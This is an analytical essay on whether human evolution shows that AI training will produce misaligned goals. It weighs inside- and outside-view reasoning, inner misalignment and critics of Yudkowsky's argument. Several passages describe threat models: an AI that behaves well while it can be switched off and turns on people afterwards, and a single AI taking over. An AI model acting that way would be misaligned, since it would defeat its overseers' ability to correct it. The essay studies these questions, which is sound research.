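# Can one observed case ground predictions about dangerous AI? Inside-view and outside-view reasoning

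## What is the dispute, and what are the inside and outside views?

A forecaster can take the inside view, reasoning from the details of the case at hand and ideas about what causes what, or the outside view, reasoning from how similar cases turned out in the past. People who argue about whether advanced AI will be dangerous use both, and they disagree about which one a given argument uses. Much of that disagreement concerns a single past case, the evolution of human beings by natural selection.

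Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), relied on that case in *AGI Ruin*, an essay he posted on the forum LessWrong on 5 June 2022. The essay is a numbered list of reasons why he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle as wide a range of problems as people can, to kill everyone. In item 15, he writes that a reader who looks for a reason to disregard human evolution "has an inside view, which they will label an outside view".

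Yudkowsky means that these readers give great weight to other past events, such as the record of earlier technologies, and believe that they are simply consulting history. They give little weight to human evolution, although it is a case of an outside optimisation process producing a general intelligence and none of those other events is. In his view, they have already decided, from a theory of their own, which parts of history matter. MIRI still hosts a lightly edited version of the essay with this passage unchanged.

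### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky spreads the argument over several items and never sets it out in order. Put together from items 15 and 16, it runs roughly like this:

1. The best evidence about what happens when an outside process of optimisation produces a general intelligence comes from cases in which one did.
2. People know of one such case: natural selection produced human beings.
3. Natural selection worked on a single, exact criterion, success in spreading genes, and humans do not pursue that criterion as their goal.
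4. The mismatch opened up late, after human intelligence had become general and while human abilities were growing very fast by the standards of natural selection.
5. AI developers also use an outside process of optimisation, and they are trying to produce general intelligence with it.
6. So people should expect a generally intelligent AI to end up with goals other than the criterion its developers trained it on, and should expect the mismatch to open up late, near the point where the AI becomes dangerous.

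The first premise is implicit in the essay. The charge of mislabelling depends on it, because a reader who prefers other kinds of evidence has made no mistake if they are just as good. The premise about lateness comes from item 15, where Yudkowsky puts the arrival of farming about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year human takeoff and says that the break with genetic fitness came only afterwards, with technology such as contraception. The claim that humans do not pursue genetic success comes from item 16, as does the phrase "the only case we know about".

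Besides the case of human evolution, he says in item 16 that he sees deep theoretical reasons to expect the same result again, and item 21 gives one of them. Training corrects a system's false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, but a system with the wrong goal may behave perfectly well in every situation that comes up in training, in which case nothing corrects the goal. This is a causal argument about how training works, so it is an inside view by the ordinary definition, and its strength doesn't depend on knowing how humans came about. It is easy to confuse this argument with the evidence from human evolution. A reader already persuaded by the argument will take human evolution as confirmation, while a reader who doubts the argument has only the one case to go on.

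Yudkowsky also argues for different conclusions in different parts of the essay. In item 16, he argues only against proposals that assume heavy training on a simple criterion will produce a system whose goal is exactly that criterion. One counterexample can refute an assumption that strong. In item 15, he asks the reader to be sceptical of anyone who ignores the warning. The essay's overall forecast, that everyone will almost certainly die on the present course, depends on many further premises about speed, power and the lack of second chances.

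Critics often address a shorter version of the argument. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a critical essay, reconstructs it in three lines: evolution is analogous to a loss function (the numerical measure of error that training reduces), humans do not want to minimise that loss, and therefore AIs will not want to minimise theirs. The essay also raises the objection that evolution is not a person and has no goals, but grants that the loss-function wording avoids this problem. The short version omits the premise about lateness and the claim about which evidence deserves weight, so an answer to it can leave much of item 15 unaddressed.

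### Kahneman's textbook

The terms "inside view" and "outside view" come from the psychology of planning. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Daniel Kahneman describes how he came upon the distinction in the 1970s. He had assembled a team to write a curriculum and textbook on judgement and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of Friday meetings, the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to deliver a finished draft. The answers clustered around two years, ranging from one and a half to two and a half.

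He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, about other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch. Fox realised as he answered that about 40% of the teams at a comparable stage had never finished. The rest, as far as he could recall, had taken seven to ten years. He rated the present team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway, and the book took eight more years. By then the ministry's enthusiasm had faded, and nobody ever used the textbook.

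The team's two-year figure was an inside view. Its members extrapolated from the number of chapters they planned and the time the first two had taken. Those two turned out to be the easy ones, and no one could have listed in advance the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic delays that would slow the rest. Fox's figures were an outside view. The earlier curriculum teams formed the reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the present one. The 40% was a base rate, the frequency of an outcome within the reference class. Fox already knew about the earlier teams when he wrote down his own estimate, which fell well within the group's range, but he had never connected that knowledge to his forecast.

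Kahneman starts from the base rate, which is the best guess for someone who knows only which category the case belongs to, and then adjusts for the details of the case. To guess the height of a woman from New York City, for example, he would start with the city's average and raise the guess on learning that her son is the starting center of his school basketball team. In his own story, he writes, the close match between Fox's figures and the eight years was "surely a fluke", and the argument for the outside view has to rest on general grounds, provided that the forecaster has chosen the reference class properly.

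Kahneman and Lovallo argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Later writers have stretched "outside view" to also cover ideas such as deferring to what other people think, and the EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* notes proposals to drop the term. Only the older meaning matters for Yudkowsky's charge.

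### Reference class forecasting

Bent Flyvbjerg, a researcher on large construction projects, turned the outside view into a procedure. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, gives three steps:

1. Identify a reference class of similar past projects, broad enough for meaningful statistics and narrow enough to be truly comparable.
2. Establish the probability distribution of outcomes in that class, which takes credible data on a sufficient number of projects.
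3. Compare the project at hand with the distribution to find its most likely outcome.

The procedure had large errors to correct. Actual costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7% for rail projects, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads, and the forecasts had not improved in the 70 years for which Flyvbjerg had data. They tended to be too low, whereas poor data or crude models should have produced errors scattered around zero. Flyvbjerg attributes this bias to optimism and to deliberate understatement by people who wanted their projects approved. In 2004 the British government adopted the method for appraising large transport projects.

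The method works in this setting because hundreds of finished railways and bridges exist. Their recorded costs include the effects of every strike, flood and design error, whether or not anyone foresaw it. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019) makes this point about a Canadian hydroelectric scheme. The forecaster does not have to imagine what will go wrong or judge how competent the team is, and so cannot misjudge either. The spread of outcomes across many cases also shows how far a typical project differs from the average.

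A longer version of the procedure by Lovallo and Kahneman (2003), which Collins, in *The outside view*, quotes in full, adds a correction for the forecaster's own unreliability. Suppose that a studio executive expects a film to sell $95 million of tickets, that comparable films average $40 million, and that the executive's past forecasts correlate with results at 0.6. The standard correction keeps 60% of the distance from the average:

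40 + 0.6 × (95 − 40) = 73

The corrected forecast is $73 million. (Lovallo and Kahneman give $62 million, because their formula removes 60% of the distance between the forecast and the average when it should keep 60%. Under their formula, a perfectly reliable forecaster would have to abandon the forecast and adopt the average.) The calculation needs an average over past cases and some idea of the forecaster's record. For AGI, nobody has a record, because no forecast of how it turns out has come due yet, and the average depends entirely on which past cases are included.

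Flyvbjerg himself acknowledges that an outside view may fail to predict extreme outcomes that have no precedent, and that the right reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. Both problems apply to AGI. The size of the class is another difficulty. McKinsey Quarterly remarks that a reference class "might be five cases or 500", and Yudkowsky's has one. He insists so strictly on comparable cases that he has too few for statistics, while many of his opponents accept less comparable cases to get a larger class.

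An example from Lovallo and Kahneman gives some support to Yudkowsky's charge of mislabelling. A manager plans a plant to make olefins, a family of industrial chemicals, with a new processing technology. The obvious reference class is existing olefin plants, but other chemical plants that introduced new processes may be a better guide, because the newness of the process may affect the outcome more than the product does. To choose between the classes, the manager needs a view about what causes plants to run late or fail, so the outside view depends partly on an inside view. The charge also applies to Yudkowsky's own choice of class, because he picked out "an outer optimiser producing general intelligence" as the feature that matters based on his beliefs about how optimisation works.

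### The terms of the evolutionary case

An outer optimiser is a process that shapes a system by selecting or adjusting it against a criterion. Natural selection is one, because gene variants that lead to more copies of themselves become more common. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, is another. It measures the network's error on a task, slightly adjusts all of the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Neither process needs foresight or intentions, and the system it produces need not have goals. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bottle cap. The cap keeps water in because a person searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything.

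An inner learner is a system that an outer optimiser has shaped and that itself learns and pursues goals. The human brain is the standard example. Most organisms are not inner learners. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a plant, which carries out heuristics that evolution selected in advance. People make plans, which lets them do things that are new from the standpoint of evolution, such as building computers. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "mesa-optimizer" for a closely related but stricter idea, a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Good performance on a task does not show whether a neural network does this, because that depends on the network's internal workings.

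Inclusive genetic fitness is an organism's success in spreading its genes, both through its own offspring and through its effect on the offspring of relatives. The biologist W. D. Hamilton weighted the effect on each relative by relatedness: one half for full siblings, one quarter for half-siblings, one eighth for cousins. This leads to Hamilton's rule. If an act costs the actor *c* offspring and gives a relative *b* extra offspring, and *r* is their relatedness, then selection favours the act when *rb* is greater than *c*. Selection would therefore favour giving up one offspring so that a full sister can raise three more, since half of three is more than one. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, describe natural selection as leading organisms to look "as if" they were designed to maximise inclusive fitness. An organism can look that way without having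 any notion of fitness. Yudkowsky calls the criterion very exact and very simple, which slightly overstates how settled it is, since Wild and West were writing to rebut colleagues who want to replace it with a different measure.

Inner misalignment is a mismatch between the criterion that an outer optimiser applied and the goals that the resulting system has. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, and training does not favour one goal over the other. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent may use the skill it learned in training to reach the red objects instead of the doors. In the human case, their example is a person who decides not to have children. A separate problem, which they call outer alignment,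 arises when the criterion fails to capture what the programmers wanted. An AI could have either problem or both.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the comparison in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their example, a taste for sugar was a workable proxy for nutrition until people could manufacture sweets. They argue that AI developers are in the same position as natural selection, because developers push a system towards certain behaviour without knowing which internal drives produce it. Hubinger and colleagues had used the same comparison more cautiously. In a footnote they call it an evocative analogy and "to some extent, an existence proof", and say that they do not expect it to survive close scrutiny. Much of the later dispute is about whether the comparison is stronger evidence than that.

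### Where people can disagree

The dispute combines several disagreements, and a person can agree with Yudkowsky on only some of them. One is whether alignment failed in the human case. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, by Jacob Cannell, denies that it did. If Cannell is right, the argument's main factual premise is false.

Even if natural selection did fail, it might still be too unlike AI training for the failure to carry over. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves stress one large difference in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025): natural selection could shape brains only through a small genome, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly. In 2022 Yudkowsky had given almost the same point, that gradient descent has "less of an information bottleneck", as an example of the rationalisations he expected from readers. By 2025 he and Soares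 were using it to argue that AIs are unlikely to acquire the human kind of friendliness. So both sides accept the difference but disagree about whether it weakens or strengthens the case for expecting dangerous AI.

Even if the resemblance is close, it is unclear how much anyone can learn from a single case. One failure in one attempt could mean that failure is nearly inevitable, that it is fairly common, or that this attempt was unlucky. How much the case should change a forecast therefore depends on the other evidence, including the other past cases that Yudkowsky's opponents prefer and, increasingly, the behaviour of trained AI systems.

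## Did natural selection fail to align humans with its own objective?

Everyone in this dispute accepts that people use contraception and care about many things besides their genes. They disagree about whether this amounts to failure. The answer depends on whose reproduction counts and how high a standard one sets for success.

### What people want

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Nate Soares uses hypothetical offers to argue that natural selection failed to align humans with its objective. One offer would replace a person's enjoyment of beautiful scenery with reasoning that better serves the same purposes, such as steering them towards safe places with plenty of food, without putting off potential mates. A being that cared only about its inclusive genetic fitness would accept at once, but Soares says he would refuse. In a harsher version, the person dies and their atoms are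 used to make a machine that spreads their genes as effectively as those atoms can. For a true fitness maximiser, this would be close to the best possible offer, but most people would find it abhorrent.

Human behaviour supports the same conclusion. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a written dialogue between Jacob Cannell and the LessWrong user TekhneMakre, TekhneMakre observes that few men take much interest in donating sperm, and that very many people have sex while avoiding pregnancy even though they could raise children. Some men do go to great lengths to father children through sperm donation, and a few have committed serious crimes to do it, but these cases are rare enough to make headlines.

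This picture of human motives is also the usual one in evolutionary psychology. According to a reply under Soares's post, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby founded their approach in the late 1980s on an explicit rejection of the idea that animals or people decide what to do by maximising fitness. In their account, selection produced many separate psychological adaptations, each responding to something that used to go along with fitness, such as food, mates or the welfare of kin. When the environment changes, the adaptation keeps responding to its old cue.

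Soares concedes that no small change to human psychology would greatly raise a person's fitness, since selection would probably have found such a change already. He also accepts that most people care about their children, but he thinks this is different from caring about genes. He doubts that parents would feel that almost everything of value had gone if their children could move into silicon bodies.

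The world's fertility rate has fallen from 3.31 live births per woman in 1990 to 2.25, according to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024). A population needs about 2.1 to hold its size, and Pew Research Center notes that, on the UN's figures, Africa is the only region above that level, at 4.0. Rates are much lower in many rich countries. The UN's estimates for 2026, which the bank MUFG tabulates in *Startling Math of TFR* (2026), are 1.62 for the United States, 1.23 for Japan, 1.03 for China and 0.76 for South Korea. Of the 20 largest economies, only Saudi Arabia is above 2.1.

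In a paper covered by IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026), Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick argue that the world's fertility rate has probably already fallen below replacement. They put the replacement rate closer to 2.20 worldwide, because more children die young in poor countries. They expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, whereas the UN expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

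Low fertility is weaker evidence of failure than it looks, though. In any population of constant size, the average woman has about two children who survive to adulthood, whatever people want. Human numbers grew very slowly for most of prehistory, so having two surviving children is not new. But parents in rich countries could now keep many more children alive than they choose to have. Richer and better-educated people also tend to have fewer children, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people wanted descendants above all and had only lacked the means.

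### When the break came

Yudkowsky's argument requires that the mismatch exists and that it appeared late, well after human intelligence became general. He explains the timing by a burst of new technology that came too quickly for natural selection to respond. People also began to reflect more on themselves and to take more of their aims from culture, so many of the conditions that had kept behaviour in line with fitness failed at about the same time. He adds that this happened just before humans became "lethally" dangerous to natural selection. A commenter on Cannell's post gives this figurative word a more concrete meaning by suggesting that people may soon rewrite their own genes at will or move their minds onto hardware that has no genes.

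Kaj Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023) disputes the history, arguing that people controlled family size long before modern contraception. He takes examples from *The Anthropology of Childhood*, a survey of how different cultures treat children. The Ache, foragers in Paraguay, disposed of roughly a fifth of their children. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of the 141 births in one field study ended in infanticide. The Tapirapé of Brazil allowed three children per family. Cannell adds that devices resembling condoms are at least 5,000 years old.

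Sotala concludes that a desire for sex was never enough to produce descendants, because a baby that nobody wants to look after soon dies. Parents also needed a separate desire to raise children, which they always weighed against other things. Farmers, who can put children to work, have larger families than foragers, for whom children are a burden. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that wealth is returning people to forager habits. If he is right, these motives still work much as they always did.

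These facts count against any account in which contraception suddenly separated sex from reproduction, but they weaken Yudkowsky's argument less. Infanticide is a very poor substitute for contraception because the mother has already gone through the strain and danger of a pregnancy. It may also have increased foragers' fitness, since a mother who can carry only one small child might lose both if she tried to raise two. That explanation doesn't apply to a couple in a modern city who stop at one child.

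An early reply to Sotala argues that no new drive needs to have appeared, because the same drives had different effects on reproduction in the new environment. So the motives were probably never aimed at fitness, but the results visibly diverged from it only late. This still supports the warning about AI, because a developer who watched only the results would have seen nothing wrong for most of human history.

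### Judging by the size of the species

Cannell thinks these arguments judge alignment by the wrong measure. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he scores each species by the number of copies of its genes. He puts humans above 10,000, compared with 1 for a typical great ape species. He thinks that complaining that people don't think about fitness faults a detail of the design while ignoring how well it performed. A brain running on 20 watts cannot work out how each action will affect future gene copies, so a bundle of rough drives may be the best available way to spread genes. He also doesn't see a problem in many individuals leaving no descendants, since selection works through such differences.

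In the dialogue, Cannell puts the argument in symbols. Let *B(W)* be how good a state of the world *W* is by the standards of human brains, and *E(W)* how good it is for human genetic fitness. For about 10,000 years, people have been changing the world to raise *B*. If *B* and *E* were badly mismatched, *E* should have fallen, but it rose enormously. He infers that whatever mismatch exists did little harm.

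He says that if natural selection had really failed, there would have been a series of species that became intelligent, lost interest in reproducing and died out. Archaeologists would be digging up cities built by intelligent dinosaurs and elephants, but they have found none.

The missing ruins are poor evidence, however. If only one species has ever built a technological civilisation, there would be no ruins of others, no matter how dangerous the transition is. As a commenter points out, intelligence may be so rare that no other species got far enough to fail. Or intelligent species may usually become non-biological, in which case the first would do so before a second appeared.

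There is a more basic problem with using total numbers as the score. Within a species, natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not the species grows. In the same comment thread, TekhneMakre gives the example of a gene that makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than other members of the species, while every copy of it slightly reduces everybody's reproduction. To put numbers on this, suppose that carriers have 5% more offspring than non-carriers, and that once everyone carries the gene, all of them have 20% fewer offspring than they otherwise would. If the population was stable before, its size is now multiplied each generation by

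1.05 × 0.80 = 0.84

The gene has spread to every member of a species that is dying out. Selection would have removed a gene with the opposite effects, even though it would have made the species more numerous.

Another commenter objects that relative frequency is an absurd measure of success, because a gene that cut a population from a million to ten would count as a complete success if all ten carried it. Cannell replies that selection acts at several levels, so groups and species with such genes tend to lose out to others. TekhneMakre answers that selection between species is far weaker than selection between genes within one species. TekhneMakre has the stronger argument about what shaped the human brain. Cannell says that humans succeed by any reasonable measure, but a species always holds 100% of its own gene pool, so a large population is not evidence of success by the relative measure.

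TekhneMakre also objects that the population explosion was a side effect. People developed technology for their own reasons, and the power it gave them let more of them survive. On this view, finding out what people want requires looking at what they do when they are free to choose. Cannell answers that anyone who calls the growth temporary is assuming the future collapse the argument was supposed to establish, and that only the past counts as evidence. This seems too strict. What people now want and intend is also a fact about the past and present, so a forecast that uses it is not circular.

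Others defend Cannell's conclusion by pointing out that selection is still happening. People who want large families will leave more descendants, so that desire should eventually spread. But this takes many generations, while human technology changes within a single generation.

Katja Grace widens the criterion further in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2023). In its broadest sense, she writes, natural selection favours whatever tends to exist, and humanity has a decent chance of existing for a very long time and spreading through space. Critics in the comments call this group selection under a new name. One also notes that survival is useful for almost any goal, so it is unsurprising that humans pursue it. For the same reason, an AI with goals its developers hated would also be good at surviving.

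### Was there an objective to miss?

Sotala's main argument would make the whole question of failure misleading. He holds that fitness is a measurement of how strongly selection favours a trait, and that natural selection has no standing objective for humans to have missed. His worked example is a breeder who likes pale moths. The breeder has 100 moths, each with two copies of a colour gene, and among them are 120 pale copies and 80 dark ones. The breeder picks out the moths that look pale enough:

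| Gene copies | Moths | Chosen to breed |
|---|---|---|
| Two pale | 36 | 36 |
| One pale, one dark | 48 | 36 |
| Two dark | 16 | 8 |

If each chosen moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm to the next generation, the pale version goes from 120 copies to 5,400 and the dark version from 80 to 2,600. Dividing gives the fitness of each:

5,400 / 120 = 45

2,600 / 80 = 32.5

The breeder wanted pale moths, so it would be odd to describe the breeder as optimising for fitness. The two figures measure how strongly the breeder favoured one version of the gene over the other. The theoretical paper *Concepts of fitness and selection* supports this reading. It compares four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that under each, fitness can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection.

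The trait that selection favours in nature also keeps changing. Most peppered moths in England were pale until industrial soot gave dark ones better camouflage, and pale ones returned when the air cleared. Some bacteria evolve a toxin together with its antidote. Once every surviving neighbour is immune, making the toxin wastes energy, so selection removes the toxin, then the antidote, and then favours the toxin again. Selection can also lower average fitness. When some bushes evolve trunks, they shade out their neighbours, but once every plant is a tree, they all spend energy on wood and bear less fruit than they would as bushes.

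Sotala thinks it is more accurate to say that natural selection favoured particular traits, including the desire to have children and protect them. People still have these desires. In one 2022 survey, only 22% of respondents neither had children nor wanted any. He tentatively suggests that the human case is weak evidence that an AI's trained goals would last, since developers can keep selecting for one thing, whereas natural selection favoured a mix of many things.

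The early reply to Sotala's post accepts most of the biology but rejects his conclusion. It argues that dark moths spread in sooty cities because they survived and reproduced better there, and that pale moths spread later for the same reason. The criterion was still survival and reproduction, but the environment changed which colour met it. The breeder, by contrast, chooses a colour first and then arranges for moths of that colour to reproduce. The reply compares natural selection to the training of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. A tactic that beats weak opponents may earn reward early in training but not later, although the program is still rewarded for winning. Sotala answers that every reward pushes AlphaGo towards the same kind of final position, whereas selection pushes the bacteria first towards making a toxin and then towards not making it.

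The reply seems right about the criterion. Sotala can conclude that selection succeeded because he describes selection in terms of the drives it produced, which makes success easy to achieve. Success still isn't quite automatic, since the wish for children could have faded under modern conditions and mostly has not.

The exchange narrowed the disagreement. Sotala came to distinguish two claims. He accepts that a drive keeps operating after its effects have drifted away from whatever selection favoured, so no one should assume that trained behaviour will keep its intended effect in new conditions. He does not think human history supports the stronger claim, that the behaviour will by default drift until it is practically unrecognisable. His critic replied that the worry about AI depends only on the first claim. An AI might please people while they could switch it off and turn on them once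 they couldn't, without any change in its goal.

TekhneMakre also changed position, and by the end of the dialogue no longer thought that evolution has goals of the kind a person has, because it does not plan and has no preferences about the long-run future. But the argument from human evolution requires only that a process can select strongly for one thing and produce an agent that pursues another, and a process without goals can do that. Soares had already agreed that evolution cannot want anything but did not find this reassuring, since an AI might decide that humanity's muddled wishes don't add up to clear goals either.

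### Traits or molecules

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (January 2026) argues that people who think selection failed to align humans are counting the wrong kind of gene. Biologists use "gene" in two senses. A molecular gene is a stretch of DNA, and a Mendelian gene is a unit of heredity that passes a trait from parent to child. Selection acts on Mendelian genes. If it favoured copies of the molecule, we would expect animals to pack each cell with spare copies of their DNA, which would take very few resources. They don't, and human red blood cells discard their DNA altogether.

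The essay applies this to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that people may care about passing on some of their traits, but not about genes specifically. It argues that passing on traits is exactly what spreading one's genes means. Most people want a future with many people who resemble them, so most people are at least "somewhat" aligned with natural selection. This also weakens Soares's example of the silicon children, who might inherit their parents' traits without any DNA.

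The point about molecules is correct, but the step from there to alignment is weaker. Selection works on the differences between people, but the traits that make someone recognisably human are common to everyone, so a childless person's wish for those traits to continue is fulfilled when other people have children. Wanting some descendants is also very different from wanting as many as possible. A commenter under the essay says that people have far more babies than chance would produce and far fewer than they could, and that whether to call this aligned is a matter of interpretation.

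The essay explains the shortfall by arguing that selection could have given people a stronger urge to have babies, and probably didn't because a stronger urge had disadvantages. People who were less absorbed in reproduction may have been better at keeping a community going, and eventually at building the industrial civilisation that multiplied human numbers. This is possible but hard to test, and it explains people's evolved drives better than it explains why people today pass up so many opportunities to reproduce.

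### One couple, several verdicts

A healthy, well-off couple might choose to have two children even though they could raise eight. If the mother carries one copy of a rare gene variant, each child has a one-half chance of inheriting it.

| Unit | Maximising | Doing well | Not collapsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The couple | Fails: six children short | Passes: two children replace two parents | Passes |
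| The mother's gene variant | Fails: one copy expected, where four were possible | Depends on how many children other people have | Probably passes: a three-in-four chance that at least one child inherits it |
| The species, if every couple did the same | Fails | Passes on present numbers | Passes for centuries, with a slow decline |

The middle entry depends on how many children other people have, because selection concerns relative frequency. At South Korea's rate of 0.76 births per woman, an average carrier passes on 0.38 copies of the variant, so this couple's one expected copy increases the variant's relative frequency. At Africa's rate of 4.0, an average carrier passes on two copies (ignoring deaths in childhood), so the same couple's one copy decreases it. Soares and TekhneMakre mostly argue from the top left of the table and Cannell from the bottom right, so both sides can be correct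 about the facts.

### The standard that bears on AI

Whether humans maximise fitness has little bearing on whether an AI would be dangerous. An AI could fall well short of maximising its training criterion and still be harmless, and Yudkowsky doesn't require more than harmlessness. In his essay on MIRI's site, he writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment", and that he would accept a powerful AI with a less than even chance of killing a billion people. Cannell's standard is close to this. He explains in his comment thread that by success he means only an outcome that isn't near zero. By that standard, natural selection has not failed to align humans so far.

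The relevant test is whether the result collapses once a system can remake the conditions that shaped it and nothing can correct it any longer. While the system still depends on those conditions, a mismatch in goals can do little harm. Soares expects even a partial mismatch to grow once the system has that power, because when someone pursues a goal to the extreme, the best outcome for that goal tends to be far from the best outcome for a slightly different one. Humans are only beginning to acquire this kind of power over their own biology. Their history so far shows that an outer optimiser can produce minds with other goals, but we don't yet know whether its criterion survives once those minds are in full control.

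Whether the unit of comparison is a population or an individual also matters for AI. Cannell's optimism relies on individual oddities averaging out across large populations, and he expects power to be shared among many AIs in a similar way. If a single AI could take over, the right comparison would be with a single human being. Cannell also considers this case, imagining one medieval person who takes over the world by magic. He puts the chance that the resulting world would still be reasonably good for human genetic fitness at between 50% and 90%, and says that for AI this would still mean a high probability of doom.

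## Is natural selection similar enough to AI training to count as evidence about it?

Even if natural selection produced minds with goals other than genetic fitness, AI training might work too differently for that to be evidence about AI. Defenders of the comparison accept most of the differences that critics cite but argue that the comparison doesn't depend on them.

### The two processes side by side

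Natural selection changes a genome, which then grows a brain that learns for decades. The only feedback that reaches the genome is how many copies of each gene variant enter the next generation. The human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases, each one of four letters, so at two bits per base it holds about 750 megabytes. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out in the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, all the information natural selection accumulated about building a brain had to fit in that space, much of which holds repetitive junk.

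Gradient descent adjusts the network's parameters directly, with no intermediate stage of this kind. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, about a thousand times as much as the genome.

A third process matters to the dispute, which is the learning that a brain does between birth and death.

| | Natural selection | Within-lifetime learning | AI training |
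|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | A genome | The connections in one brain | Every parameter in a network |
| Feedback | Gene copies in the next generation | Pleasure, pain and failed predictions, from moment to moment | Error or reward on each batch of examples |
| Product | A recipe for a brain that still has to learn | A person with particular habits and values | The trained network itself |
| Who chooses the feedback | Nobody | Mostly the genome, partly parents and culture | The developers |
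| Inspection and retraining | None | Parents and teachers see behaviour and can respond to it | Developers can test the network, read some of its internal workings and train it again |

### Pope's two-level process

Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, argues that these differences make human evolution useless for forecasting AI. He is mainly arguing against the "sharp left turn", Nate Soares's name for a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour does not. Humans look like a precedent because their abilities grew enormously while their brains changed very little.

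Pope explains the human leap by what used to happen to learning. In most species, it goes like this:

1. The animals of one generation learn throughout their lives, making billions of small adjustments to their brains.
2. They die, and what they learned is lost.
3. Differences in reproduction slightly change the species' genes.
4. The next generation starts learning from scratch.

Humans found a way around the loss by passing on part of what they learned through culture. Pope estimates how much this mattered. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each brain makes about 1.2 billion updates per generation, while the genome gets one. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives in culture, then

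1,200,000,000 / 10,000 = 120,000

so culture accumulates information roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes do. This treats one brain update as worth at least one generation of genetic change, which nobody has measured, but the gap would survive a large error.

On this account, the leap happened because a huge amount of learning had been going to waste, and AI training has no comparable waste. Gradient descent stores what a model learns in its parameters, which developers keep. They usually train each new model from scratch, but each one uses so much more computing power than the last that recovering the old computation would add little.

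Pope lists what AI developers would have to do to repeat the human leap by the same mechanism:

- deliberately create an obvious inner optimiser, with a training criterion of its own that makes no mention of human values
- give it billions of times more optimisation power than the outer process has
- let it run with no supervision, limits or intervention from the outer process.

He compares this to fitting a car with landmines for hubcaps. If one bizarre company did that and its cars blew up, other car makers would learn nothing about their own cars.

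Pope makes a related argument about goals. Each person's brain starts fresh and trains on the experiences of its own time, so comparing ancestral with modern behaviour means comparing separate training runs, not one trained brain in two environments. The usual worry about AI is that a single trained system will behave differently after its release.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, disputes nearly all of this in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023). He thinks an inner optimiser could be dangerous without being deliberate or obvious, and without an advantage of billions, as long as it is better at the relevant tasks. He also thinks the danger remains if the outer process is present but weak. Natural selection still acts on culture (celibate religious orders, for example, limited their own numbers), but too slowly to keep culture in line with reproduction. As for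 the separate training runs, he finds it no more comforting if values depend so heavily on the details of each run, since developers keep training more capable systems on new data with new methods.

Pope's reply uses probabilities. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. For the human leap to be strong evidence, it would have to be likely if optimisation in general tends to cause such leaps, and unlikely otherwise. Pope thinks that the two-level process would have caused the leap in any case:

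P(leap | general tendency) / P(leap | no general tendency) ≈ 1 / 1

If the leap was equally likely with or without a general tendency, it gives no reason to change one's mind about whether that tendency exists. Mowshowitz asked readers to imagine the opposite history, in which civilisation took millions of years of steady progress and people consciously pursued genetic fitness. That history would have made AI look safer, so the actual one must make it look more dangerous. His logic is right, but the effect could be tiny. Suppose the leap was certain given a general tendency and 95% likely without one. Someone who initially gave the tendency a 50% chance would move only to 1 / 1.95, or about 51%, whereas a history without a leap would have taken them to zero.

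How much the leap counts as evidence therefore depends on how sure we can be of Pope's explanation, and he is surer than the evidence allows. Other animals also learn from their parents by imitation, so a way to pass on what individuals had learned existed long before humans. Culture may have mattered less for preserving this learning than for creating a new kind of search, spread over many brains, through which people discovered things like fire and trade. No one knows whether AI development will produce an equivalent. Pope accepts that progress could become very fast if AIs do AI research or gather their own training data. He expects these changes to be less abrupt than the human one and easier to test in advance, but Mowshowitz thinks they closely resemble what people did when they began to teach one another.

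### Which way the bottleneck cuts

Pope's explanation of the leap does not by itself remove the mismatch in goals. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu address that mismatch more directly in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They argue that natural selection's control over motives is coarse because it can influence behaviour only through the genome, which contains very little compared with the brain and nothing of what the organism learns in its lifetime. They compare natural selection to training a procedure that in turn trains a neural network. The network's quirks would be hard to predict from the criterion used to train the procedure, but that tells us little about a network that developers train directly.

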